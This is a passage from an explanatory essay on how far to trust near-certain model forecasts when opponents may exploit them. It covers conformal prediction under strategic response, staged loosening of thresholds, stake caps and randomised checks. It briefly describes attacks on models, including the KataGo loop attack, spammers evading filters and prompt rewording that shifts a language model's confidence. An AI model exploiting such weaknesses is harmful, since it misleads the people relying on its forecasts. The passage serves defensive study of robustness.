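| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| 80% | 97.9% | 89.9% | 80.9% |
| 60% | 95.9% | 79.9% | 61.9% |

In most of these cells, the chance of failure comes mainly from (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*), which doesn't depend on the stated probability. With *s* at 95% and *r* at 50%, increasing the stated probability from 99.9% to 99.9999% would raise *P* only from 97.4% to 97.5%.

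### Estimating *s* and *r*

Part of the doubt about *s* comes from ordinary error, and there is some evidence of how common that is. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Another approach is to check separately whether the theory, the model and the calculations are adequate. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

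The remaining doubt is about opponents. A user can ask who would profit from an error, what those people can see, and how many attempts they get. An audit of recent cases is better evidence, but it has to examine the cases that received near-certain scores. Suppose attackers submit 1% of all inputs and get every one scored at 99%, while 10% of genuine inputs score that high. Attacked inputs then make up 9% of the 99% group, so *s* is 91% even though 99% of all inputs are genuine. An audit also covers only past cases, and attackers can submit more inputs later.

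To estimate *r*, the operator can pay people to attack the model. The resulting estimate is probably optimistic, because a real opponent may have more time or a better idea. A user should avoid counting the same doubt twice. For example, someone who has already lowered a forecast because a stranger offered to bet against it should not also lower *s* because the stranger may be well informed.

Both *s* and *r* are guesses, so the formula's result is less exact than it looks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how societies should treat warnings about AI and other risks, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. Someone who has to choose can't avoid them, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is right, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. A user who takes the stated 99.9% at face value is guessing too, because they assume *s* is 100%.

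Often the user needs to know only whether *s* is above or below a threshold. With *r* at 50%, the 98-cent contract is worth buying if *s* is above 96.2%, and with *r* at 5% the threshold is 98.0%. A buyer who can't say whether *s* is 90% or 95% should therefore decline at either value of *r*. Ord and colleagues used this method on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it would take a substantive argument to justify a figure that low.

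They also recommend seeking a second, independent argument, since two are less likely to both fail than one is to fail alone. This helps less against an opponent. The loop attack on KataGo also beat Leela Zero, so agreement between two Go programs that learned in much the same way would have offered little reassurance.

### What an AI system can report

If a system applies the discount itself and publishes only *P*, a user who doesn't know this may apply it again. With *s* at 95% and *r* at 50%, a second discount turns 97.4% into 95.0%. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay about disagreement between people, separates a person's own reading of the evidence from the belief they hold after allowing for other people's views. It argues that the person's own reading is usually more helpful to publish, because others can then combine it with what they know. An AI system could likewise publish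 *p* and whatever is known about *s* and *r* separately.

| What to report | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tested population | "99%, from 40,000 payments made between January and June, with no test against deliberate evasion" | Users may ignore the qualification |
| A separate figure for opposed cases | "99% in ordinary games, 3% against a program trained to beat this version" | Someone has to run the second test |
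| A forecast for each response | "99% if the rival keeps its price, 70% if it cuts it" | The user still needs to know which response is likely |
| No figure | "Untested against opponents, so a person should decide" | Reviewers have limited time |

For a language model, the tested population should include the wording of the prompt, because rewording it can change stated confidence by 30 points. The figure for opposed cases should come from tests that the operator ran, because a second percentage made up by the model is no more trustworthy than the first.

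Forecasts for each response are useful when the response is a decision the user will make or can observe, though scoring them honestly requires special rules. Giving no figure is better when nobody has a reasonable estimate of *r*, or when publishing any number would make that number wrong. But if cases without a figure go to human reviewers, opponents can overload them. If a company can review 80 apps a day by hand, an attacker who submits thousands of doubtful ones can keep the reviewers busy while a dangerous one waits in the queue or gets a hurried check.

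### Prediction sets when people respond

A system can also report a prediction set, which is a list or range of possible outcomes built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The usual method is conformal prediction:

1. Take past cases that the model did not learn from, and score each one by how badly the model's prediction fitted what happened.
2. Sort the scores. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, note the 90th smallest.
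3. For a new case, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than that.

If the new case arises in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set therefore contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. A target of 99% needs at least 99 past cases, and 99.9% needs at least 999, because with fewer the set has to include every possible outcome. These numbers are lower than the rule of three requires because the guarantee is an average over many possible batches of past cases, and with an unlucky batch the set can contain the true outcome less often.

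*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. It describes people in an image-labelling study who made their own judgement first, then checked whether it was in the set.

The guarantee no longer holds when people change their behaviour in response to the model. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) restores it for responses the designer can describe in advance. For each past case, the method scores every response on the designer's list, such as the changes a spammer could feasibly make to an email, and keeps the worst score. It then sorts these worst scores and continues as before. The resulting sets contain the true outcome with the chosen frequency, whichever listed response people make.

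They set a target of 90% and tested the method on an email collection, against spammers who altered their messages to keep the label "spam" out of the set.

| How the spam filter learned | Ordinary sets contained the truth | Sets that allow for response | Increase in average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the usual way | 15% | 91% | 1.06 labels |
| By repeated retraining on altered messages | 40% | 90% | 0.38 labels |

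There are only two labels, so a set containing both doesn't help the user. The average increase of more than one label suggests that many of the sets had become useless for this reason. The second filter was harder to fool, so its sets needed to grow much less. Allowing for opponents' responses can show how uncertain a weak model's predictions are, but reducing that uncertainty requires a better model.

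The method assumes that a response changes the model's inputs but not the correct answer. That holds for spam, which remains spam however the sender words it, but not for a forecast that changes the outcome of an election. The method also assumes that the list of responses is long enough. In simulations, the guarantee held when opponents made less effort than the designer had allowed for and generally failed when they made more, unless the designer had already allowed for so much effort that more of it hardly changed the inputs. Certified calibration for image classifiers similarly depends on a limit on the size of the attacker's changes.

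### How much feedback a guarantee can survive

Planning for every listed response can be wasteful if people settle into one. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study prediction sets that are valid once repeated retraining has settled on a stable model. Their results depend on *L*, a limit on how much the data can change when the model changes by one unit.

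When *L* is close to 1, a small error in measurement causes a large error in the forecast. Suppose a bank announces that its risk of default is *θ*, and the announcement makes the true risk *a* + *Lθ*. The announcement is correct only if *θ* is *a*/(1 − *L*), which is 50% when *L* is 0.9 and *a* is 5%. If the bank mistakenly uses 6% for *a*, it gets 60%. Feedback has multiplied the error by ten, so to forecast as accurately as it could without feedback, the bank must measure *a* ten times as precisely, which takes about 100 times as much data.

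In general, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)². Compared with *L* = 0, it is 4 times as much at *L* = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Once *L* reaches 1, no method works in every situation with that much feedback. However much data it uses, it can't guarantee prediction sets that contain the outcome at the chosen frequency and still rule anything out. Some of those situations may still be manageable, but you can't tell which from *L* alone.

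Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating *L* from pilot projects and, if it is too high, giving the model's output less weight in decisions. In their lending example, *L* is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the concentration of applicants near the approval threshold. A bank could therefore reduce *L* by setting the threshold where there are few applicants.

On real credit data with simulated manipulation, ordinary 90% intervals contained the truth much less than 90% of the time as manipulation increased, while the new method stayed close to 90% by using wider intervals. In a simpler simulation without feedback, it took roughly 200 cases to bring the excess failure rate below two percentage points. A two-point excess may be tolerable for a 90% target, but it would triple the failure rate of a 99% target. At the rate given by the theorem, cutting the excess to a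 tenth of a point would take 400 times as much data.

This approach suits lenders and borrowers better than banks and thieves. Its sets are valid only in a stable state, but Dalvi's spammers and spam filter never settled into one, and similar contests don't have one. Csillag's sets still apply to such contests if the list of responses is good.

### Loosening a limit in steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a way to start using a model before knowing how people will respond. The user sets a limit on average loss and begins with a threshold so strict that the model can do no harm, such as referring every loan application to a person. After each batch of results, the user may loosen the threshold as long as

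measured loss + statistical margin + *τ* × size of the step ≤ limit.

The measured loss is the loss the looser threshold would have produced on the latest batch, and *τ* is the user's assumption about how fast people's responses can increase it. Suppose the limit is 5%, the measured loss is 2% and the statistical margin is 1%, which leaves two percentage points for people's responses. If those responses can raise the loss by at most one point for each point of loosening, the user can loosen the threshold by up to two points.

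With a probability the user chooses, every threshold along the way, including the last, stays within the limit, and the last is not much stricter than necessary. The proof requires *τ* to be large enough and responses to change smoothly, so the guarantee would not protect a bank from thieves who do nothing until the threshold reaches a certain level and then all arrive at once.

Li and colleagues simulated credit applicants who lowered their apparent risk when doing so could get them approved. The system approved low-risk applicants automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. The loss was the share of all applicants whom the system wrongly approved. This loss stayed within the limit when *τ* was as large as the theory requires, and also for some smaller values. A larger *τ* meant more and smaller steps.

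The limit in that test was 30%, far from near-certainty. With 2,000 cases per batch and up to 100 steps, the simplest version of the statistical margin is 4.4 percentage points, which is too wide to ever confirm that a 1% limit is met. Reducing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 152,000 cases per batch. Sharper versions need fewer cases, but if the data are too scarce, people continue to review every case, as they did at the start.

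### Planning for the worst case and limiting stakes

A natural, cautious way to use a prediction set is to find the worst outcome in the set for each action, then choose the action whose worst outcome is best. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies this rule for people who want a high chance of at least a certain benefit and whose actions don't affect the outcome. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) build a separate set for each action, which extends the rule to cases where the action does affect the outcome.

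They tested it on a marketing experiment in which the seller had randomly chosen which of 64,000 customers received an email. They assigned values to the possible results.

| | Customer visits the website | Customer doesn't visit |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Don't send it | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If the set for "send" contains only "visits", the worst result of sending is 0.90, so the seller sends the email. If the set also contains "doesn't visit", the worst result is 0.10, and not sending is better even if a visit is quite likely. For targets from 80% to 98%, Zheng and Jin's separate sets contained the true outcome about as often as intended and gave a higher guaranteed value than a method with one set for both actions. But at the strictest targets, hardly any customers received an email. The customers also weren't trying to defeat the rule, so the test doesn't show how well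 it would work against people who were.

Worst-case planning makes sense when the worst case would be ruinous, but it gives up too much in small, repeated decisions. Someone who always planned for the worst would never buy the 98-cent contract, even if *s* were 99.99%, because they could lose the 98 cents.

A user who limits the stake can act on a forecast and survive its failure. Slight overconfidence can greatly increase the stake that seems justified. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, the share of wealth to put into a contract is (*P* − price)/(1 − price). At a price of 98 cents, a bettor who believes 99.9% should stake 95% of their wealth, one who believes 98.5% should stake 25%, and one who believes 97.4% should stake nothing. The first two beliefs differ by only 1.4 points, and nobody can estimate *s* nearly that precisely,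 yet the bettor with the higher estimate could lose almost everything.

A cap on stakes is often more useful than a better probability estimate. The cap can be a delay as well as a limit on the amount. Holding an unusually large transfer for a day gives the bank's customer time to notice fraud and barely inconveniences an honest payer. The cap needs to apply to the total as well as to each case, because a thief who finds one error can use it 10,000 times, and 10,000 payments of £100 come to £1 million.

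### Committing in advance, randomising and keeping secrets

A user can also decide how to act before seeing the forecast. If a bank risks more money whenever its model is more confident, an opponent gains by raising the model's confidence. If the bank caps the amount it risks, the opponent gains nothing by raising confidence past the level at which the bank reaches the cap. But opponents can learn a fixed rule and plan around it, as thieves do when they spend just under a limit.

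Randomising checks can help when opponents adapt. Suppose a thief gains £100 from a payment that nobody checks and loses £400 if someone does. Stealing pays on average only if the bank checks less than 20% of payments. If the bank checks a random 21%, the thief does better by not stealing, even if the bank announces the rate. If it checks the 20% of payments with the highest scores, a thief who can keep the score low faces no risk. The bank must keep the random draw secret. Random checks also inconvenience honest customers for no reason that the bank can explain to them.

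Keeping the policy itself secret may not help. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) study a leader who chooses a strategy each round and a follower who can't see it in advance. The follower forecasts the strategy from past rounds and picks the best reply to that forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the leader's long-run average payoff can't exceed the payoff from announcing the best possible strategy.

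This is because the follower's forecasts are right on average. Across all the rounds in which the follower gave a particular reply, the forecasts average out to what the leader did, so that reply was also the best one to the leader's average strategy in those rounds. The leader therefore did no better in them than it would have by announcing that average strategy. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that a leader who doesn't know the follower's aims at first can learn enough to reach the same payoff.

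The theorem applies to airport patrols and to loan applicants who adjust to a lender's rule. It assumes a long contest, aims that don't change and a follower who finds out after each round what the leader did. Secrecy can still help while the follower is learning, and against opponents who learn less well. But many secrets don't last long. A thief who halves the range with each attempted purchase can find a spending limit anywhere between £1 and £1,024 in about ten attempts. Capping the number of attempts per card may therefore protect the bank more than hiding the spending limit.

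Openness about a system has benefits and risks. Researchers found KataGo's flaw because they could run a copy of the program, and its users are better off knowing about the flaw. An honest customer who knows a bank's limit can split a purchase or call the bank first. Outsiders can check a claim of 99% only if they can see how the operator tested it. But publishing a limit also means criminals don't have to search for it.

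A reasonable compromise is to publish the policy, the test results and the rate of random checks, but withhold individual scores, the random draws and the details of recently discovered attacks. Individual scores are especially valuable to attackers because they can use each one to see whether their last change helped. How much a secret threshold saves a working bank has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

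### What it costs to doubt a sound forecast

All of these precautions do some harm when there is no opponent. Suppose a forecaster must publish either 99.9% or the heavily discounted 62%, and one of the two is correct. Publishing 62% when 99.9% is correct worsens the expected log score by 0.47, while publishing 99.9% when 62% is correct worsens it by 1.97. Misplaced trust is therefore about four times as harmful as a needless discount, but publishing 99.9% is still better unless the chance that 62% is correct exceeds about 19%. A forecaster who can publish any number should use the formula, which gives a number between the two.

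Ord and colleagues address the objection that their argument could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. A similar test is useful for near-certain forecasts. Before discounting a forecast by more than the usual allowance for mistakes, a user should be able to describe who would gain from an error and how they could cause it. Nobody is trying to make a rain forecast wrong, so the usual allowance is enough. A bank's fraud score needs a larger discount, and so does a language model's assessment of a document that its sender wrote to persuade the model.

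A trader who declines good contracts out of doubt may never add up the missed gains. The trader can measure the loss with a small random sample of the declined contracts, as can be done with blocked payments. If nearly all the sampled contracts turn out well, *s* was higher than the trader thought, though this may no longer hold once opponents learn about the sample.
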